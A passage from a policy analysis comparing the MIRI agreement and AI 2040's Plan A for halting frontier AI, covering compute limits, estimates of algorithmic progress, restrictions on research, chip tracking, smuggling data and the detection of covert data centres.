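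The MIRI agreement permits an application only if it does not advance general abilities toward superintelligence. This is easy to judge for a program that reads X-rays, but harder for scientific discovery, which the agreement also lists as permitted. A system that is good at designing chemistry experiments may also be good at designing machine learning experiments.

The agreement restricts research as well as training, because developers could otherwise make AI more capable without using more compute. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips. Officials would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. They could later extend the restrictions to other routes to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, as a candidate, and restricting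 it could obstruct whole brain emulation.

Plan A starts stricter and later becomes more permissive. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a first stage in which each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world stops training new models. Existing models stay in use, so inspectors need only confirm that the chips are running inference. Taken literally, the ban on training would stop even the small and narrow training runs that the MIRI agreement allows.

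In Plan A, training resumes after a long negotiation under the rising capability ceiling, and companies can sell the stronger AI they build. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train leading models must publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers can keep their work private. The plan therefore eventually allows much of what the MIRI agreement forbids, including training far more capable general-purpose models.

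The plans also treat research findings in opposite ways. A country violates the MIRI agreement if it publishes or teaches banned research. Plan A requires countries to publish their research, so that they can see what others are doing and enforce the rules, but anyone with hidden chips can use the published methods too.

A rising ceiling also requires somebody to decide when to raise it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor all use of computing but contains no procedure for making decisions. Plan A would need a default like the one in the MIRI agreement, which keeps existing limits in place if the US and China disagree about a change.

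### Cases that strain the limits

Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding its successes. The MIRI agreement counts this as training, but producing the attempts is inference and can use much of the computing. A company could produce the attempts separately, or pay another company to do so, and then train on only the best ones. The AI Futures Project's US proposal would close this gap by having companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data produced by their customers' use. The MIRI agreement would need a similar rule, or a clear requirement to count the computing spent on the attempts.

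A finished model can also do better if it works longer on each problem. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that this makes thresholds based on training compute less useful, and that inference, unlike big training runs, does not need large central sites. The MIRI agreement restricts research into better inference algorithms but sets no limit on how long a permitted model may run.

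Long inference can also lead to a better model. In a method called iterated distillation, developers train a model to quickly give answers it previously needed long inference to reach, then repeat the process. GovAI's report warns that this may speed up progress toward AGI. The training step would count under the agreement, but the long inference before it could look like ordinary use.

Fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training, often for a particular purpose. Because the model is already capable, a small amount of computing may achieve a lot. This is a reason for the agreement's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models, about 3 percent of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3. Anyone could still fine-tune a model without asking if they used less than 10^22 FLOP.

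Because the limits apply to single training runs, a developer could split the work across several runs. Someone with sixteen chips could fine-tune the same model ten times in ten weeks, keep each run just under 10^22 FLOP, and use almost 10^23 FLOP in total without reporting anything. A stricter rule would count all the training a model had ever received. It might also have to count the computing used to produce the model's training data.

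Splitting a training run across sites is more dangerous because it saves time. Sixty groups of sixteen chips, costing about $30 million at 2025 prices, could perform 10^24 operations in 12 days if they worked together with perfect efficiency. Slow connections between the sites would reduce that efficiency, perhaps by a lot. The MIRI agreement would forbid this arrangement because it treats chips that share a workload as a single cluster, but inspectors would still have to find them. The agreement also forbids research into this kind of training. Such research would otherwise make small groups of chips more useful to a violator.

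### Existing models and the control of inference

Under a ban, governments could require companies to keep the unpublished weights of existing models in monitored data centres, but they could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that people would go on using openly released models, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them. Chinese developers have focused on open-source models, so a ban adopted now would probably leave some fairly advanced models publicly available.

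The 16-chip limit does little to restrict the use of these models. Suppose one of them uses 100 billion weights at a time, and so performs 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token (a short piece of text). Inference often uses chips inefficiently, so assume a tenth of the useful speed in the training example. Sixteen chips would still produce about 8,000 tokens a second, enough to run 160 copies of the model continuously at 50 tokens a second each.

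If those copies could do useful AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues concede that this applies to any model that can substantially automate AI development or cause a catastrophe through inference alone. In August 2025 they thought existing AIs were not obviously capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that checking how people used AI might become impossible if capabilities kept advancing before an agreement.

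The strongest models have probably passed that point, since AI already does much of the leading companies' research. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a 2026 policy report, finds empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation of AI research, but says it is less clear how much this will accelerate AI. The concession in the MIRI agreement applies once a model can automate a substantial part of the work, well before full automation.

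The AI Futures Project already wants more than training limits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. Lifland's example of Plan S is the MIRI agreement. It is less clear whether openly released models have passed the same point, but it would be unwise to draft a ban now on the assumption that they have not.

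Controls on inference could cover which models people run, what they use them for, or both. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could check whether a data centre runs only approved models and avoids forbidden uses. The AI Futures Project would have auditors judge whether a particular use counts as AI research, and thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. AI research could be hard to distinguish from other work, because fixing a bug in a shop's website and fixing one in a training program require much the same skill.

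Its rule about nine-month-old models would avoid some of these judgements about capability, but it would not work in a complete halt. Nine months after training stopped, every existing model would be old enough for companies to use in research. A ban would need a fixed cutoff date instead, chosen to exclude any model that could do substantial AI research.

Controls at monitored sites would not affect the 160 copies that someone could run on their own sixteen chips. A limit of eight chips would still allow 80 copies. These AIs would also need computing to test their ideas, and sixteen chips can complete only about one 10^22-FLOP experiment a week, even if none of them are used to run the AIs. How much protection this shortage of computing gives depends on how far AI researchers can get with small experiments.

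## How better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power

A limit on training compute restrains AI only while dangerous capabilities take a lot of compute to reach, and the amount they take keeps falling. Suppose that better methods divide it by a factor g each year. After t years, the compute needed for a given capability is

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

where C(0) is the amount needed today. Someone with a fixed amount of compute B can reach the capability after ln(C(0)/B) / ln(g) years.

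For example, suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored, perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, or 1/200 of that amount. A year's work on those chips will be enough after 4.8 years if g is 3, and after about 20 years if g is 1.3. In either case, the limit would fail before a 30-year project ended. For the limit to hold for 30 years, g would have to stay below about 1.19, which means that methods could improve by no more than about 19 percent a year.

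Lowering the chip limit would help only for a short time. At g = 3, inspectors would have to cut it from sixteen chips to one within two and a half years to keep the same protection, and would then have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could do that, and think it would be wrong to try.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

The MIRI agreement's figure of 3 for g comes from a 2024 study of language models led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues also quote the study's estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Nearly all leading language models since 2017 have used this design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 for g, also citing research from 2024.

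Some later estimates are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with compute when the training method stays the same, and credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Their central estimate of g is about 6. But the estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation they use. It is 4 with Llama 2 and 20 with Llama 3.1.

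Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This guess is meant to include post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions, which most estimates largely miss. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5. The main estimate measures how quickly the compute needed to run a model, not train it, has fallen.

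All these figures come from statistics on existing models, and the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and they improved their methods while building larger clusters, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Epoch AI also notes that the high estimates look odd. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a g of 10 implies that the later model's methods were about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests two explanations: much of the gain came from better training data, and some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

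### Whether the gains carry over to small clusters

The second explanation matters for a ban because a violator would probably have far less compute than the companies whose models produced these estimates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it by training small transformers with modern components removed, one at a time and then together, and comparing them with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced.

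The 2024 study estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold gain at small scale from all the changes they tested combined. Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolated to the compute of a notable 2023 model, the advantage is 352-fold. A second change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, also helps larger runs more. Together the two changes account for 88 percent of the gain they reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that for somebody limited to 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, or roughly 1.3 times a year.

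That reassuringly low figure does not apply to the violator in the example. Sixteen H100s perform 10^16 FLOP in under a second. Over a year they perform 50 million times as much, which is more compute than the 2023 model in the extrapolation used. At that model's scale, Gundlach and colleagues get a rate of about 2.1.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, worked at a scale between these two. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the models on fairly easy tests. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. Better data contributed a factor of 12 over the six years, and better model designs contributed a factor of 3.7. The experiment left out data written by AI and could not detect improvements that help only larger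 models.

The table shows how long it would take for each estimate to close the 200-fold gap in the example.

| Source of the estimate | g | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | 1.3 | 20 |
| Patel and Han, at up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 12 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the scale of a 2023 model | 2.1 | 7 |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 | 6 |
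| The 2024 study | 3 | 5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 3 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2 |

A ban might slow algorithmic progress even if it didn't restrict research. If much of the past progress came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, further gains would shrink once nobody could scale up. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, including legal ones, to have this effect. They add that researchers without large clusters might not recognise an important invention, because its advantage could look modest in a small experiment.

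But progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer's estimated 352-fold advantage is larger than the 200-fold gap in the example, so one more invention of that size would close the gap at once, however slow progress had been until then. The 352-fold estimate is uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the trend had to be extended across five orders of magnitude. Under a ban, g would probably fall below 3, but nothing in this evidence suggests that it would stay below 1.19 for 30 years without further restrictions.

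### Why a long ban would have to cover research

The case for restricting research can be set out as follows.

1. An AI's capability depends on its training compute and on the methods and data that its developers use.
2. If a ban limits only compute, people will go on improving methods and data.
3. If they do, dangerous capabilities will eventually be within reach of hardware that inspectors cannot monitor.
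4. Nobody can take back a method once it has spread.
5. A ban that has to last for decades must therefore slow the research too.

Few people dispute the first premise. Many gains have been found to depend on scale, but the second premise still holds because others do not. Patel and Han could measure the gains they studied in training runs one-thousandth the size of those that would need approval under the MIRI agreement, so researchers could keep looking for such gains without approval.

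The third premise follows from the formula unless progress reaches a limit, and current methods are probably far from one. Scher and colleagues note that people learn from much less data than AI models do, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist. They worry most about sudden advances. Governments would see steady progress weakening the ban, but they might get little warning of a new design as important as the transformer.

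*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, supports the fourth premise. It classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but a failure of chip monitoring as recoverable. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would probably need some limits on research. That seems too strict for a short pause. At g = 3, six months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.7, and governments could lower the compute limit to match, though they could not keep doing so for 30 years.

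### How governments would restrict it

Under the MIRI agreement, each country would outlaw the most dangerous research and have a domestic agency enforce the ban. The agency would explain the rules to people working in nearby fields, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. Governments could begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want legal, paid work. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests requiring an export licence to publish or share certain AI research.

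The countries would also need to check on each other. Scher and colleagues propose several methods:

- American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview.
- Officials would keep track of where former AI researchers work, because a group that disappeared from public jobs might have joined a secret project.
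- The two countries would place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI companies.
- Whistleblowers could report anonymously. Confidentiality agreements would not bind them, and member countries would offer them and their families asylum.

The agreement's list of approved training methods would also help expose secret research. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in a permitted training run, they would have evidence that somebody had been developing new ones.

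These checks are practical only if few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 named contributors in the papers and announcements for six leading models, and estimated that the top companies employed around 5,000 technical staff in 2025. They estimated that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to contribute, though perhaps only hundreds are critical. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

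Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. At that rate, 5,000 people would become 12,000 in a year. Governments could still keep track of 12,000 people, especially if they paid many of them to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, set a precedent by helping to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. But a small secret team would be hard to notice, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might be able to develop a different approach to AI.

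### The comparison with nuclear secrets

The closest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Officials can release whatever they consider safe. The MIRI agreement would give a similar role to a division of its technical body, which would define restricted research and update the definition as the field developed.

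Courts have never fully tested the law. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. A ban on AI research could face the same challenge and would affect many more people.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it first looks. Governments developed the first ones in secret, while the knowledge behind AI is already spread across companies, universities and public websites in many countries. Someone who learns how to design a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, whereas a better AI method reduces the amount of scarce hardware its user needs.

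Nuclear secrecy also had a different purpose, which was to keep American knowledge from rivals while American research continued. An AI ban is supposed to stop the research everywhere and let rivals confirm that it has stopped, so a government that classified its AI work would make other countries more suspicious. A precedent closer in purpose is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to hold off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they understood the risks. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that AI researchers would do this voluntarily, given the money at stake and the prestige of making AI more capable.

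### Costs to science and safety work

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They expect little effect outside AI, because narrow applications would stay exempt. But a better way to train a model of proteins may also work for a general-purpose model. And if most recent gains came from better data, as Patel and Han's results suggest, a ban would have to cover data as well as algorithms to prevent similar gains, which would affect people who sort and filter text for many ordinary purposes.

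A ban on everything that improves general-purpose models could also block techniques that alignment researchers need. Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers at Anthropic invented it to make models harmless, but Gundlach and colleagues list it among methods that make models more capable in practice. Officials could license such work in a few monitored places, but progress would be slower and fewer people would check the results. These drawbacks are much greater if the long project is alignment research on AI models than if it is human enhancement.

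The restrictions might also target the wrong kind of AI. Scher and colleagues say that approaches other than today's neural networks would probably need far less compute, and that their proposed agreement would not survive if one succeeded. Officials could extend the restrictions to such approaches, but they would first have to recognise which unfashionable idea was about to work. Restrictions on publishing, funding and hiring would at least keep such a project small. If the approach needed large experiments to show its promise, as the transformer's history suggests some do, the limit on compute would hold it back too.

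### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and job records can help detect secret AI research only while people do that research. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate AI research. AI already does a growing share of this research, so a secret project could now employ fewer people. Fewer people might then report the project or be noticed missing from their old jobs.

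Tadepalli examined whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement with no increase in chips or human researchers, which is close to the situation that a ban on compute alone would create. In the model, AI must take over more kinds of research task quickly enough that the tasks left to humans don't hold up the rest. The computing power needed to run AI must also fall quickly enough for a fixed stock of chips to support enough AI researchers. On the central estimates, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the acceleration.

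Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The simulations only reflect the spread of uncertain published estimates, so this is not a 49 percent probability, as Tadepalli stresses. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed to test ideas and train new AI models, which a ban would restrict most tightly. Epoch AI thinks shortages of compute would probably prevent a runaway acceleration, though it does not rule one out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow the process but not stop it.

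AI researchers could undermine a ban without a runaway acceleration, just by keeping g at its historical level while human researchers were idle. Data is one area where they might succeed. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find many improvements in data simply by training models on different datasets and comparing them. Sixteen H100s could run about 140 experiments a day of 10^19 FLOP each, the largest size that Patel and Han used. Many of the results would be misleading, because ideas that look good in small experiments often fail in large ones, but the small experiments would take little computing power.

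Research restrictions would therefore have to cover AI systems as well as people, which is another reason to control inference.

### Making the research public instead

AI 2040's *Plan A* would instead make all AI research public. If a government thinks a line of research is dangerous, it can raise this with the other governments, and they can agree to forbid that research. Plan A restricts particular methods after people have seen them, while the MIRI agreement restricts broad categories of research in advance.

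Publication has advantages for a deal between rivals. A company gains little from racing to find a better algorithm if its competitors can copy it immediately. Publication also lets outside researchers check whether a company's safety claims are sound. Keeping algorithms secret between the US and China would be risky, because if their inspectors learned of a way to build superintelligence with little computing power, both governments would have it and each could use it in secret.

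Banning a method after it is published would not stop people from using it on hidden chips. Plan A therefore aims to reduce the harm by steering companies toward progress that spreads less easily. Most improvement is meant to come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. Among new methods, the plan favours those that help only large clusters, or that depend on huge collections of training tasks that outsiders would struggle to copy.

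Evidence that many past gains depended on scale gives this strategy some support. The strategy offers less protection against an unexpected discovery that works on small clusters, because researchers cannot reliably predict what they will find.

The length of the delay also affects the choice. In the sixteen-chip example, a ten-year delay would survive if methods improved by less than 70 percent a year. For a 30-year delay, the limit is 19 percent. Plan A needs about a decade, so it can accept some leakage in return for seeing what its rivals are doing. A project that needs 30 or 40 years has much less room for published advances, and would probably need the MIRI agreement's restrictions even though they would harm science.

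## Finding hidden chips and secret projects

Inspectors can enforce limits on training only at sites they know about. A country could obey every rule in its declared data centres and still train a forbidden model in an undeclared one. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, which describes the listed sites accurately, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. To judge a declaration complete under a ban on AI, inspectors would need to be confident that no dangerous amount of computing lies outside the declared sites.

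That definition needs to specify a threshold number of chips, because inspectors might be almost certain that a country is not hiding a million chips and still have no idea whether it is hiding 5,000. The threshold also falls as algorithms improve.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well each part of an AI agreement would hold up as the number of chips needed to pose a danger fell. They conclude that governments could still track new chips and monitor known sites, but could no longer find hidden sites. The eight proposals they compared, including the MIRI agreement, focus mostly on known sites.

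### Tracking new chips

Counting chips at the factory is easier than searching for them later. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, because so few companies do this work. TSMC, for example, dominates both the manufacture of AI chips and the advanced packaging they need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

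*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. It argues that a state already holding the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000.

Tracking misses chips stolen on the way to a declared site. It also covers only the types of chip that officials choose to count, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. Chips made inside a suspect country are also hard to count. Huawei, for example, makes AI chips in China, and other countries could count them only if China let inspectors into the factories. Secret factories are less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a factory for leading AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly, and that even a simpler one would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

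If tracking works, a violator cannot replace hidden chips that fail. One critic, commenting online on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, suggested that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half of a hidden stock failed every five years, only a sixteenth would still work after 20 years. But algorithms that improved by 15 percent a year would make up for the loss, and every estimate of past algorithmic progress in the previous section is higher. Chip failure therefore helps a long ban only if restrictions on research also hold.

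### Counting the chips that already exist

Governments would need to find the existing chips once, at the start. A few large companies own most of them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known corporate owner. The rest are harder to trace. About 1.1 million are in Chinese hands, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit would rise with the world's stock of chips. If investigators lost track of the same share of 200 million chips, about 10 million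 would be missing.

Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are, and the same data link only 15 percent of them to identified buildings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes more than 500 large installations from public information, and estimates that they contain 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. Governments could do better than either project because they can demand sales contracts and delivery records.

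Financial and trade records can also show where chips have gone missing. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Many servers contain no AI chips, however, so such a mismatch gives investigators a reason to look further but does not prove that anyone diverted chips.

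### Evidence from chip smuggling

The US has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. These export controls provide the best available evidence of how many chips can get past a government's controls.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts outside China, with indictments and news investigations that described about 282,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI discounted this total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

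The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, probably between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who did not use these sellers. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges, and combined the results.

| Method | Median (H100-equivalents through 2025) | 90% range |
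|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median estimate for smuggled chips is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. It depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25 percent, partly because investigators detect around that share of tax evasion. It gives the 90 percent range for this share as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

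Two cases make up almost 90% of the smuggling on Epoch AI's list. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations on the list, and some of the missing chips may not have reached China.

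Earlier estimates were similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But the estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. News reports provide more direct support. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that six outlets separately found evidence of large-scale smuggling. One smuggler reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, they would reach the MIRI agreement's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five days.

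Public records are more useful for tracing the routes that restricted chips take to China than for estimating how many arrive. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It reports that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

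C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives examples of the purchases, including four older Nvidia A100s for a research institute under China's industry ministry. Assuming a price of $30,000 a chip, the purchases and shipments together come to about 500 chips, less than 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the total.

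The Chinese state may also have taken part. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) relays a report that China's spy agency has run a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article, puts the value of restricted chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. It also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress at the start of December that the company had broken no trade laws.

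Smuggling would be harder under a ban. It is now legal to sell these chips inside China, and the Chinese government has no duty to help the US find them. A ban would require it to help, and would require new chips to be tracked from the factory. But China would also have to declare hundreds of thousands of chips that it was never supposed to have. It would be more likely to declare them if the coalition promised not to punish anyone for chips declared by a deadline.

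### Searching for data centres

Data centres turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and large ones need conspicuous cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph this equipment without the host country's permission. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says infrared images could also help, especially when inspectors can follow them up.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need. They rely on a test in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

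The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to perform 10^24 FLOP, again assuming 10^15 useful operations per second per chip.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visibility if nobody tries to hide it | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very high | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of its size | 28 hours |
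| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | 4 months |

Concealment makes detection less reliable for sites of every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100,000 chips would be hard to conceal, but that inspectors could not entirely rule one out.

Electricity records can reveal a site that draws the same large amount of power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories do this too. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as the smallest data centre in the table, so it would not stand out. A government running a secret project could also order the electricity company not to cooperate. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but the government could refuse them permission to fly over.

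More efficient chips will weaken all these signs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that electricity use is already unlikely to expose secret clusters of a few thousand chips. The paper's example cluster of 5,000 chips would need about 5 megawatts, half the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

### Informants and inspections

People and documents can expose a site that looks ordinary from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests collecting information from suppliers of specialised data centre equipment and from news reports and social media. Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications and recruit informants. A secret project can limit these traces by staying small, so that it needs fewer suppliers and workers.

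Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, MIRI considers a network of tiny clusters, each too small for the agreement to monitor. A large network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI argues that the organisers could never be sure that every technician would keep the network secret.

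The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them exposes it. If each of N people independently has a chance r of exposing the project in a given year, the project stays secret for that year with probability (1 − r)^N. With 1,000 people and a chance of 0.1 percent each, the probability of staying secret is 37 percent for one year and less than 1 percent for five. With 100 people, it is 90 percent for one year and 61 percent for five. AI that does much of the research would let a project keep its staff small.

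The calculation probably overstates how reliable whistleblowing is, because the workers' chances of speaking out are not independent. A government would choose loyal people for a secret project, and they would all have the same reasons to fear punishment.

Challenge inspections let one country demand access to a site that the other has not declared. Under the MIRI agreement, the US and China could choose these sites at random or because of a specific suspicion. One method is much more effective than the other.

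Evidence that is far too weak to prove a violation can still make inspections much more effective. Suppose that 300 of a country's million suitable buildings contain secret clusters. Inspecting 100 buildings at random gives only a 3 percent chance of finding a cluster. If satellite images and other evidence correctly flag 90 percent of the secret sites but also wrongly flag 1 percent of the ordinary buildings, the resulting list contains 270 secret sites and about 10,000 ordinary ones. Inspecting 100 buildings chosen at random from that list gives a 93 percent chance of finding at least one cluster.

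Inspecting innocent sites is a political problem because they will include military bases and company laboratories. During the nuclear test-ban negotiations of the early 1960s, the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year and the US wanted at least seven. War on the Rocks points out that these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators of an AI treaty would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, but with less evidence, since a training run doesn't produce seismic waves as an underground explosion does.

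### Plan A's estimate of a secret Chinese project

*Covert AI Projects*, the AI Futures Project's supplement to Plan A, models how many chips China could hide from the deal. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75 percent of the roughly 200 million that the scenario expects the world to have at the start of 2029.

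The model assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently. It also assumes that the US carries out Plan A's policies well but never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation. The figures describe what China would have when the deal begins, before inspectors and spies have spent years looking for it.

Past smuggling suggests that the assumption about the US matters a great deal. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up 3 percent of the world's computing capacity, more than twice the 1.4 percent at the top of Plan A's range. Those smugglers had more than a year and faced weaker controls than Plan A would impose. But a Chinese government project could also use chips that China had bought legally or made itself. If the US tracked chips no better than it has so far, the hidden stock could be well above Plan A's range.

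An earlier deal would leave fewer chips to hide. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Applying Plan A's percentages to that stock gives between 22,000 and 310,000 H100-equivalents.

Plan A treats the model as uncertain, saying that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could improve the analysis significantly. Its scenario assumes a smaller project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Plan A estimates that inspectors would very probably find a project of that size, but that very high confidence would come only by 2040, when it expects better technology, such as reliable lie detectors, to help. A plan that began sooner could not count on such tools at first.

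A project with the median stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could easily break the MIRI agreement's training limit of 10^24 FLOP. At 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, the stock would perform 1.5 × 10^21 operations a second and reach the limit in about 11 minutes if it could all run as one machine. In practice the project would probably have to spread the chips over many sites with slower connections. Divided into clusters of 5,000, they would fill 300 sites, and each site could still reach the limit alone in a little over two days.

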